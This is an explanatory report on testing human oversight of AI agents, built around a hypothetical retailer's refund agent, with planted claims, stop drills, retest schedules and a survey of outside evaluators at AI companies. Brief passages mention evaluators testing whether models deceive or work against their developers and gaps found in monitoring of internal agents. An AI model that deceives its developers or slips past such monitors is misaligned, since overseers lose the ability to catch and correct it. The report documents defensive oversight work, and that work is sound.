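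Of the five levels of evidence, a certificate mostly covers the first two, with some evidence of the third. A type 2 report can provide strong evidence that people operated the controls as written. A retailer that wants an outsider to stage failures has to ask for this specifically. One way is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the client and the auditor agree on the steps beforehand and the auditor reports the findings without an overall opinion. The steps could be to plant 100 wrong claims and time two unannounced halts.

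Organisations that pay for outside reviews generally report that they find something. In EY's US poll from September 2026, 92% of the organisations that used formal assurance reviews had found problems through them. EY sells such reviews, so it benefits from a high figure, but the figure is believable. Suppose a review covers 50 controls and each has a one-in-20 chance of some fault, however small. If the faults are unrelated and the reviewer misses none, the chance of finding at least one is

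1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Checking many things can therefore be enough to produce a high rate. The 92% would be more useful if EY had also published how many of the problems were serious, how many the organisation already knew about, and how many it later fixed.

### Outside assessors at the AI companies

The companies that build the leading AI models have recently given outside assessors unusually deep access, and several of the assessors have published their terms. These companies are also deployers, because they run many agents internally.

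Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, argued for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model shortly before release. But many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo was seeking this kind of work for itself, but the argument is sound. It applies to the retailer too, because trying the refund agent on sample claims does not test the reviewers, the monitor or the stop control.

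In October 2026, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

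Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

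Readers therefore know what METR concluded but cannot check much of the reasoning. Investors never see a financial auditor's working papers either, but financial auditors follow detailed public standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

Who should pay for the testing is also unsettled. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The retailer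 would have the same conflict on a smaller scale if the refund team chose and paid its own auditor. Letting the board choose the auditor would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their terms differ:

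- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its publication terms. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.
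- Transluce has six weeks and accepts no payment, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.
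- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and it does look more like consulting than auditing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these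 relationships. However, Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard, so some common rules for disclosing such conditions are emerging.

The retailer's contract with an outside tester should allow private interviews with reviewers, because a reviewer might tell an outsider, but not the manager, that everybody stops opening receipts when the queue is long. The contract should also let the tester choose the dates of drills, disclose any request for access that the retailer refused, and send the full report straight to the board.

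Giving outside testers access is a security risk because they may hold sensitive information or working credentials. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, although METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The retailer could let outside testers work on its own computers and withdraw their access when they finish.

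Outside scrutiny can lead to changes. An outside test of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring found gaps, and OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by contrast, grades the safety documents that companies publish. Grading can expose a missing commitment, but a company that promises to monitor its agents could get a high grade even if its monitors missed half of them.

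Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the US government that they will set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for auditors by hiring one who has not yet tested anything.

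### What makes a result expire

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR dated its findings, which cover 16 February to 16 March. The retailer should date its results too, and record which version of the agent was running, what tools it had, how many claims arrived and who reviewed them. When one of these changes, staff can then see which results are still relevant.

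A new model version can make an old result misleading even if the new version is better. Before switching, the retailer can run a month of past claims through both versions with payments blocked. Staff then need to judge only the claims on which the two disagree. Suppose they find 90 invalid claims that only the old version would have recommended paying, all for items the customer never bought, and 60 that only the new version would have, all with altered receipts. On these claims, the new version makes a third fewer mistakes.

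But reviewers caught 14 of 15 claims for items never bought and only six of 15 altered receipts. If all these claims went to reviewers and they performed as they did in the test, the number of wrong claims paid would be

old version: 90 × 1/15 = 6

new version: 60 × 9/15 = 36

The retailer would pay six times as many wrong claims after installing a more accurate agent. The example is extreme, but it is a good reason to retest the reviewers when the agent changes, even if the reviewers stay the same.

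The supplier may also change the model without telling the retailer. The contract should require notice, and the retailer can check for unannounced changes by giving the agent the same 500 past claims every week, again with payments blocked. The agent may decide a few claims differently each time, but if that number is normally about five and one week it is 25, someone should find out why.

New tools and permissions make harmful actions possible that no earlier test covered. For instance, if a retailer's agent can now issue store credit, the retailer does not know whether its fixed limits apply to credit or whether staff can cancel it after a customer has spent it. An increase in the number of actions to review also matters, because reviewers become less accurate when they hurry.

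New staff matter most in a small team. If two reviewers share the work equally and each catches 75% of wrong claims, replacing one with someone who catches 50% lowers the team's hit rate from 75% to 62.5%.

A result can also become outdated even if nothing inside the retailer has changed, because dishonest customers learn which claims get through. The retailer therefore needs to retest regularly as well as after each important change.

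### When to retest the refund agent

The intervals below are based on a judgment of this retailer's risks, not on a standard. An agent that could do more damage would need shorter intervals.

| Trigger | What to test again | When |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or new instructions for the agent | Decisions on past claims; reviewers' hit rate on planted claims with the new version's summaries | Past claims before the switch, planted claims in the first two weeks |
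| New tool, new permission or higher payment limit | Every route to a forbidden payment; withdrawing access; undoing the new action | Before the agent can use it |
| Change to the monitor or to what it reads | Hit rate and false alarm rate on a copy, then a few planted payments in the live system | Before and just after the change |
| More than 220 held claims a day for a week, or an expected rush | Reviewers' hit rate and waiting times at the higher load | That week, or before the rush |
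| New reviewer | The team's hit rate | Once the newcomer works alone |
| New night rota or new payment software | Unannounced stop drill | Within a month |
| A wrong refund that every control missed | At least 15 planted claims of the same kind | After staff have fixed the weakness |
| None of these for six months | Full seeded test and stop drill | Immediately |

The limit of 220 held claims is about 92% of what two reviewers can handle, so the retailer gets some warning before the reviewers run out of time.

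Not every change needs the whole set of tests. A new night rota doesn't affect whether reviewers notice altered receipts, and a sharper receipt image doesn't affect how quickly staff can halt the agent. But five minor edits to the agent's instructions may together change its behaviour as much as a new version would, so the retailer should compare the current agent with the one it last tested, not just with last week's.

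The tests should also be repeatable. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the AI companies' evaluators that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. For the retailer, repeating a test means keeping the same mix of claims, difficulty and scoring rules, but writing new claims so that reviewers do not recognise them. If the second test has more hard claims than the first, a lower score may have nothing to do with the reviewers.

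### Evidence between tests

The retailer can use the agent's logs to tell when a retest is due, by setting alerts for a new version number, a tool the agent has not used before or a rise in held claims. It should also track how long reviewers spend on each claim. If the average falls from three minutes to 90 seconds, the reviewers may have a better screen or may have stopped reading. Planting some claims would show whether their accuracy has fallen.

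Sampled reviews can detect changes in the agent's own error rate. Outside busy periods, the reviewers check 40 automatic refunds a day, or 1,200 in a 30-day month. At the usual error rate of one in 200, they would find about six wrong refunds. If the retailer investigated whenever a month's sample contained 11 or more, it would investigate needlessly about one month in 23. If the error rate doubled, it would have about a 65% chance of noticing in the first month. Combining two months' samples and investigating at 19 or more would raise that chance to about 87%, with a similar risk of a false alarm, but the fault would run for longer.

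The same method is poor at detecting reviewers' mistakes, because so few of the claims they approve are wrong. At a 75% hit rate, about one approved claim in 380 is wrong, so rechecking 300 a month would turn up fewer than one wrong claim on average. If the hit rate dropped to 50%, the average would still be below two.

The retailer can monitor its reviewers better by planting five wrong claims a week all year. These add less than 0.4% to the queue, so they are unlikely to change how reviewers behave, and they produce 65 results a quarter. The retailer should still run a larger test after an important change, because five claims a week would take three months to give a reasonably precise answer.

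Planted claims also help the retailer interpret near misses, which are wrong refunds stopped in time. Reviewers normally stop about 45 real wrong refunds a month. If that falls to 30, dishonest customers may have given up, or the reviewers may be missing more. If reviewers still catch the same share of planted claims, that suggests fewer wrong claims are arriving, although customers may also have found a trick that the planted claims do not include. If that share has fallen too, the reviewers are more likely to be the cause.

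For each near miss, staff should record what stopped the payment. A reviewer who rejects an altered receipt has done what the framework requires. But if the agent sends a wrong refund and the money comes back only because the customer's account has closed, every control has failed, and the retailer should run the same tests it would have run if the money had been lost.

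## What gets in the way inside organisations

The tests described so far need a few weeks, some invented customers and a manager willing to stop the agent for half an hour. Yet only 12% of respondents to ISACA's poll reported a shutdown process that staff test regularly. Some organisations have nothing to test, because they never built the oversight. Others have built it but can't test it safely, or worry about what a test would find.

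### Agents missing from the register

A department can set up an agent using a subscription and an employee's login. The people responsible for oversight will know about it only if the department tells them or their software detects it. In EY's September survey, 26% of large US companies said they could not detect unauthorised agents. In March, EY polled 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees and found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight.

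The 52% is a share of projects, not companies. It must also be partly guesswork, because executives can't count projects they don't know about. But 70% of the same respondents said their company managed AI approvals centrally, so many of these companies probably have an approval process that departments bypass.

Unregistered agents make oversight harder to build and to test. They have no approval points or monitor, and testers won't include them in drills. Refusing credentials to any agent without a registered owner is sensible advice, though it isn't based on measured results. It should help with agents that need their own access, but not with one that works through an employee's login.

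The retailer can at least estimate how many agents it is missing, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a scan of its systems finds 20 agents. Separately, the retailer invites staff to declare their agents without penalty, and they declare 15, of which ten were also in the scan. It has now found 25 agents, and the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

so about five are still missing. The estimate assumes that the two searches are unrelated. An agent that someone is hiding on a personal account would probably escape both, so the true number is likely to be higher.

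### Deadlines

Everyone can see when a launch is delayed, but the harm from skipping a test is uncertain and may fall on another department. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of the decision-makers in EY's September survey knew their organisation had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster. According to Neely, this means at some point, so a single bypass is enough to count. A company with a one-in-20 chance of skipping the process on each project would have a 46% chance of skipping it at least once in 12 projects. The figure also doesn't distinguish a company that skipped a form from one that skipped a security test.

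In EY's March poll, 85% of technology executives said their organisation put speed to market first and managed risks as the technology developed. This appears to show stronger pressure, but the only alternative reported was "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". An executive whose company spent two weeks on sensible tests before each launch could easily have chosen speed.

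Gibson (2026), in *AI agents are testing corporate governance*, describes another survey, in which IBM asked more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East what they do when deployment gets ahead of governance. Of these, 56% chose a middle option, continuing within agreed risk limits, and a third said they wait until governance is ready. Continuing within limits is reasonable if someone has tested them.

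The pressure to put speed first may come mostly from the top. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) reports that top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. They are often the people who can grant exceptions to the process.

Deadlines probably harm testing more than building. A team can write a policy at any time, but it can't run most tests until the agent works, and by then earlier delays may have used up the spare weeks. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers for the IT consulting firm Avanade. Among companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% had lost visibility, control or track of agents' permissions.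 Without the same figures for companies that moved slowly, we can't tell how much speed contributed to these problems.

### Authority to act on a bad result

In EY's March poll, half of executives said their governance leaders could independently halt an important AI project that failed safety and ethical guardrails. Another 42% said the board or chief executive had to intervene or approve the halt. This may not be a problem if the chief executive answers the same day, but a board that meets four times a year could leave a faulty agent running for months.

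Even full authority is of limited use without a defined standard for projects to meet. EY asked about projects that fail "established" guardrails. If a company has no such guardrails, its governance leader has no standard to cite when the sales director objects.

Governance leaders may also lack control over the money and staff needed to fix a weakness. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) describes a separate IBM survey of 1,667 executives responsible for AI, many of them chief AI officers. Only 18% had full control over AI investment decisions, and 15% full authority over AI workforce strategy. If the retailer's January test showed that it needed a third reviewer, most of these executives would have to ask someone else to hire one.

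Lack of authority discourages testing indirectly, because people lose interest in tests that change nothing, but it doesn't stop anyone from writing a framework or planting claims. The retailer can reduce the problem by agreeing before the test what will happen if the oversight fails. Neely reports that the formal assurance reviews in EY's September survey did change deployment decisions, but doesn't say how often.

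### Ownership

An agent's work often crosses departments. At the retailer, the customer service manager is responsible for the refunds, engineers maintain the agent, and the fraud manager investigates the losses. Each can reasonably assume that one of the others is arranging the stop drill.

Deloitte (2026) says that when nobody can see how AI reached a decision, it can be difficult to trace who is responsible for the consequences. It also says that people feel less ownership of decisions that AI makes. In the Avanade survey, 37% said that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

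In the IBM survey of Europe and the Middle East, almost all respondents (98%) had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. When asked who was responsible for harm caused by agents, their most common answer was the chief information or technology officer, given by only 17%. Gibson reports this as a lack of consensus. That is true across companies, but it doesn't necessarily show confusion within them or a gap between formal and practical ownership. If every company had one clear owner, and these owners were spread evenly over six job titles, each title would get about 17%.

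In IBM's survey of AI executives, 73% said their organisation had identified the decisions that need human oversight, but only 61% said it had set out decision rights clearly and applied them consistently. At least 12% had therefore identified these decisions without clearly and consistently settling who may make them.

Grant Thornton's *Without C-suite alignment, AI performance sputters* (2026) observes that companies with revenue below about $2 billion often have no chief risk officer among their senior leaders, so responsibility for risk is divided by default among operations, finance and technology.

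Without a clear owner, oversight is hard to build because nobody sets the limits, and hard to test because nobody sets the pass mark or pays for the test. The most direct evidence that naming an owner helps is McKinsey's maturity scores, which were 2.6 for organisations with a clear owner and 1.8 for those without, although accountability may itself have counted towards the score. Organisations that gave responsibility to a specialist AI governance role or to internal audit and ethics teams scored highest, but they are also likely to be larger and richer, which may partly explain their scores. Naming an owner costs almost nothing, so the retailer doesn't need strong evidence before trying it.

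### Skills

Nearly 60% of McKinsey's respondents named knowledge and training gaps as the main barrier to responsible AI practices, up from about 50% a year earlier. Many of these organisations were moving from chatbots to agents, so the rise may reflect more difficult work rather than less skilled staff.

The missing knowledge is legal, technical and managerial. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that specialists in these fields tend to discuss oversight separately. The EU AI Act leaves deployers to choose acceptable ranges for measures such as fairness, which none of these specialists can do alone. A lawyer may know that a range is necessary, an engineer how to measure fairness, and a manager what the business can tolerate.

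Boards may also underestimate the gap because of who briefs them. In Grant Thornton's survey, 75% of chief information officers (CIOs) were very confident that they could implement AI across the organisation, compared with 36% of technology staff. On privacy and security, 53% of CIOs and 31% of staff felt extremely prepared. CIOs may know about plans that their staff haven't seen, but the staff who maintain the systems are more likely to know about practical problems, such as alerts going to a mailbox that nobody reads.

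A lack of skill stops an organisation from building oversight if nobody can match a control to a risk, and from testing it if nobody knows how many false claims to plant. The testing skills may be easier to find, because the retailer already employs fraud investigators who can write convincing false claims and internal auditors who understand sampling. It may also have a plan for computer failures that it could adapt. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds*, companies usually have such plans but have not adapted them for AI.

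Grant Thornton's respondents most often wanted outside help with governance, risk and compliance frameworks (43%). Grant Thornton sells that help, and buying a framework doesn't give anyone practice in using it. The evidence for feedback on real mistakes is better. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed more hidden defects after seeing their first results, though this may be partly because they had become suspicious.

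### When there is no safe copy to test on

Surveys mostly cover the obstacles to governing AI in organisations, and seldom the obstacles to testing that governance. The evidence for the remaining obstacles, except those involving suppliers, comes mainly from how tests, statistics and courts work.

To copy the refund agent's surroundings, engineers would need to copy the order records, the email system and the card company's payment service. They can copy their own software but not the card company's. Copying real customer records creates a second place from which the data can leak, while invented records may leave out the oddities that cause failures, such as a customer who has changed name twice.

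The copy also has to behave like the original, and even two ways of accessing the same live system may behave differently. At Railway, a customer could undo a deletion made through the website but not one made through the interface that agents use.

This obstacle affects only testing. The retailer avoids most of it by testing the live system with payments blocked, and other deployers can give the live agent something harmless to act on. An agent that deletes files can delete a test volume, and one that sends contracts can send them to an address the company controls. Some actions have no harmless version. A hospital would have to use a copy to test whether a wrong dose reaches a patient's infusion pump, then check separately that the live pump has the same settings.

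### Suppliers who control the evidence

A retailer that rents an AI agent from a supplier may not see the instructions the supplier gave the agent or the steps the agent took before a payment. The supplier may withhold logs for good reasons, such as protecting other customers' data, or may not keep them. The supplier may also change the model, which can invalidate earlier tests.

In IBM's survey of Europe and the Middle East, 54% of respondents acknowledged gaps or limitations in their governance of suppliers' and partners' AI. That could mean anything from a minor gap to no coverage at all. The answers about specific practices are clearer, with 21% saying they continuously monitor risks from other companies' AI and 13% saying they require independent assurance or certification.

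Missing information from suppliers is mainly an obstacle to testing. Without logs, a tester can see that the agent paid a false claim but not whether it opened the receipt. The retailer can recover some of this information by keeping its own records wherever the agent uses the retailer's systems. If the order database records each request, it will show whether the agent looked up the purchase before paying, even if the supplier discloses nothing.

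The rest depends on the contract, and the retailer has most influence before signing. It should ask for logs, notice of model changes, permission to plant false claims, and use of the old version for a few weeks after each change. A small customer may get none of these from a large supplier, but it can still limit what the agent may do, for instance by setting its own payment software to block anything above $100.

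### Serious failures that are too rare to count

About 8% of the organisations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI incident. If every organisation faced that risk each year, each would go more than 12 years on average before having an incident, so most have no record of incidents from which to judge their controls.

A clean year is weaker evidence than it looks. If serious failures happen at random, three a year on average, the chance of a year with none is

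e⁻³ ≈ 5%

A year without a serious failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the average is below about three a year. The retailer's large number of refunds doesn't help, because the calculation is based on failures per year, not per refund. Showing with the same confidence that the average is below one a year would take three years without a serious failure. Showing that it is below one every ten years would take 30, and by then the retailer will have replaced the agent many times.

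Serious failures do not always lead to improvement either. Gibson reports that 80% of organisations in the IBM survey had an AI-related incident reach the board or senior executives in the past year. Only 40% of those organisations said they had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Some incidents may not have called for a change. IBM counted data exposure and AI-driven decision errors as incidents, so its definition was probably much broader than McKinsey's.

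Because serious failures are rare, organisations can build oversight but struggle to validate it from experience. They can instead stage failures and study near misses, as the retailer does. Companies could also pool their records. A hundred retailers with similar agents would gather a hundred years of experience in one year, provided they agreed on which failures count as serious and were willing to disclose them to competitors.

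### Staff who feel watched

Reviewers may see planted claims as a trap. If they think a low score could get them fired, they have good reason to refuse every doubtful customer, discuss suspected tests with colleagues or oppose the exercise. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Software that records each reviewer's hit rate would probably fall under that rule.

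The worry about unfairness is reasonable, because one reviewer's score in a small test depends largely on chance. Salgado-Criado also notes an older criticism, that companies can use human overseers as scapegoats.

Reporting only the team's results would therefore remove much of the threat and lose little. Since the 1970s, US pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to report near misses that nobody else saw. The retailer could likewise promise not to cut anyone's pay for reporting a wrong refund they approved.

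### Fear of the record in court

Managers may prefer not to have test results, because a failed test is written proof that the company knew about a weakness. If the retailer's agent later discloses a customer's data in the same way, the customer's lawyer will ask for those results. Managers also don't know how much of the blame would fall on them. Among IBM's survey respondents in Europe and the Middle East, 20% said the deployer and supplier should share liability in proportion when an AI system causes significant harm, 19% said deciding liability needs a regulatory framework that does not yet adequately exist, and 14% said the supplier should be liable.

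The fear has some basis in US law. Federal courts do not let people prove negligence by citing repairs a company made after the harm, but that rule does not cover a failed test from before the harm. Having a lawyer commission the test may not keep the results private either. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach to customers who were suing the bank. The bank's law firm had arranged the report, but the bank did not convince the court that it would not have obtained a similar one without the threat of a lawsuit.

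Avoiding tests also carries legal risks. A customer's lawyer can ask why a company let an agent handle personal data without ever checking its limits, and the company will have a poor defence if it chose not to find out. It is probably in the worst position if it recorded a failure and did nothing. If the retailer records the failure, the temporary limit it imposed that day and the later test that the agent passed, it can use those records as evidence that it took care.

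The law reduces this fear for some deployers. A 2005 US statute keeps certain safety reports that hospitals share with specialist organisations from being used in most lawsuits. It does not cover a retailer's tests of a refund agent. The legal risk from wrong $50 refunds is small anyway, so it should not delay a seeded test. Before testing for data disclosure, the retailer should take legal advice and decide who can fix a fault quickly.

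### Whether governance causes delay and evasion

Many managers complain that there is already too much governance and that it is too slow. In IBM's survey of 1,667 AI executives, 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,200 senior decision-makers by Sapio Research and OneTrust, which sells governance software. In that survey, 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the past year.

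Neither figure shows how long the delays were or whether they were justified. If a reviewer finds that the refund agent can open any customer's records and engineers take a week to fix it, the review has justifiably delayed the project. OneTrust's figure also counts a company even if only one of its fifty projects was delayed.

Grant Thornton found that 54% of chief operating officers cited governance and compliance as a cause of disappointing AI results, compared with 29% of chief information and technology officers. These figures are ambiguous because some executives may have meant that approval took too long, and others that weak controls had let a project fail.

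The claim that slow governance leads to evasion has more direct support. In the OneTrust survey, a third of respondents had seen staff turn to unapproved AI when the official route was too slow. In the Avanade survey, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading business information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk, and wrote that "blocking access doesn't work". KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) gives the highest figure, though the executives may be relying on rumour.

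*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026), from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, argues that organisations must manage AI's risks without stifling innovation, and that many leaders find their existing governance does stifle it. According to a summary on the State of AI website, the main case is a global financial services firm, called FinCo, which the researchers observed for more than a year. In late 2022, FinCo's staff were using consumer AI tools without permission to draft messages to clients, summarise reports and write marketing copy. In 2023 the board commissioned a comprehensive AI policy.

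A policy like this can increase the behaviour it forbids. If approval takes two months and using a chatbot on a phone takes two minutes, some employees will use the phone and stop asking permission, because asking draws attention to them. But FinCo's staff used unapproved tools before the policy existed, so it can't have caused the original problem. Chatbots also became far more popular in 2023, which would have increased unapproved use even at a firm with no rules. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to compare FinCo with a similar firm that didn't adopt a strict policy that year.

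The lesson also applies less to agents than to chatbots. FinCo's staff needed only a web browser to break the rules, but a refund agent can't pay anyone unless the payment software accepts its credentials, which the retailer controls. Evasion is still possible where an agent can act through an employee's own login, as agents could at most companies in the NewCore survey.

Many people who want AI projects approved faster also want more effective controls. In the Avanade survey, 87% of respondents said AI projects need faster authorisation, and 91% of that group said the approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI must become more effective. About 79% of all respondents therefore wanted both.

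### Lighter rules or faster tests

Suppose a slow, strict review finds 90% of dangerous faults, but only 60% of teams submit their agents to it. It then finds 54% of the faults across the company. A lighter review that finds only 70% of faults but attracts 90% of teams would find 63%, so the people who want lighter rules would be right. But a strict review quick enough to attract the same 90% would find 81%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how many teams come back when approval gets faster, but they show why it is worth trying to speed up the review before lowering its standard.

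Some delay comes from the meeting schedule rather than the standard. If the retailer's AI committee meets once a month, a proposal waits about 15 days on average before anyone discusses it, even if the discussion takes ten minutes. Meeting weekly would cut the average wait to three or four days.

The retailer can also reserve its slow checks for agents that need them. An agent that summarises meetings and can't make payments or send or delete anything could start work under standard limits on the day someone registers it. This would fit earlier advice from MIT researchers, reported in PYMNTS's *How to Manage Risks When Employees Use AI Secretly for Work*, to offer clear policies, training and vetted tools instead of outright bans.

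The refund agent needs more care, but some of its tests can wait until after launch. If staff cost $25 an hour and spent three minutes on each refund before the agent arrived, the agent saves about 90 hours a day, or $2,250. Delaying the launch two weeks for a seeded test would therefore cost $31,500. If reviewers and the monitor both failed completely during those two weeks, wrong refunds at the usual rate would cost only $7,700, so a manager could reasonably refuse to wait for that test.

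A fault that made every automatic refund wrong would be much worse. It would cost $3,750 an hour before any recovery, so a single night could cost about as much as the two-week delay. The retailer should therefore run the tests in this order.

| Test | Time needed | Possible loss without it | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run past claims with payments blocked | Two days | Unknown, since nobody has measured the error rate | Before launch |
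| Try every route to a forbidden payment or record | One day | Stolen money or disclosed customer data | Before launch |
| Halt the agent and withdraw its access | Half a day | $3,750 an hour | Before launch |
| Plant wrong payments for the monitor | Three days | $450 a day | First week |
| Plant wrong claims for the reviewers | Two weeks | $100 a day | First two weeks |

The tests before launch take less than four days and cost under $9,000 in delay. Whether the reviewers' test should come before or after launch depends on the agent's error rate, so if the past claims show that one refund in ten is wrong, the retailer should postpone the launch. For an agent that suggests drug doses, the reviewers' test should come before launch however much the delay costs, because a hospital can't take back a wrong dose the way a retailer can recover a payment.
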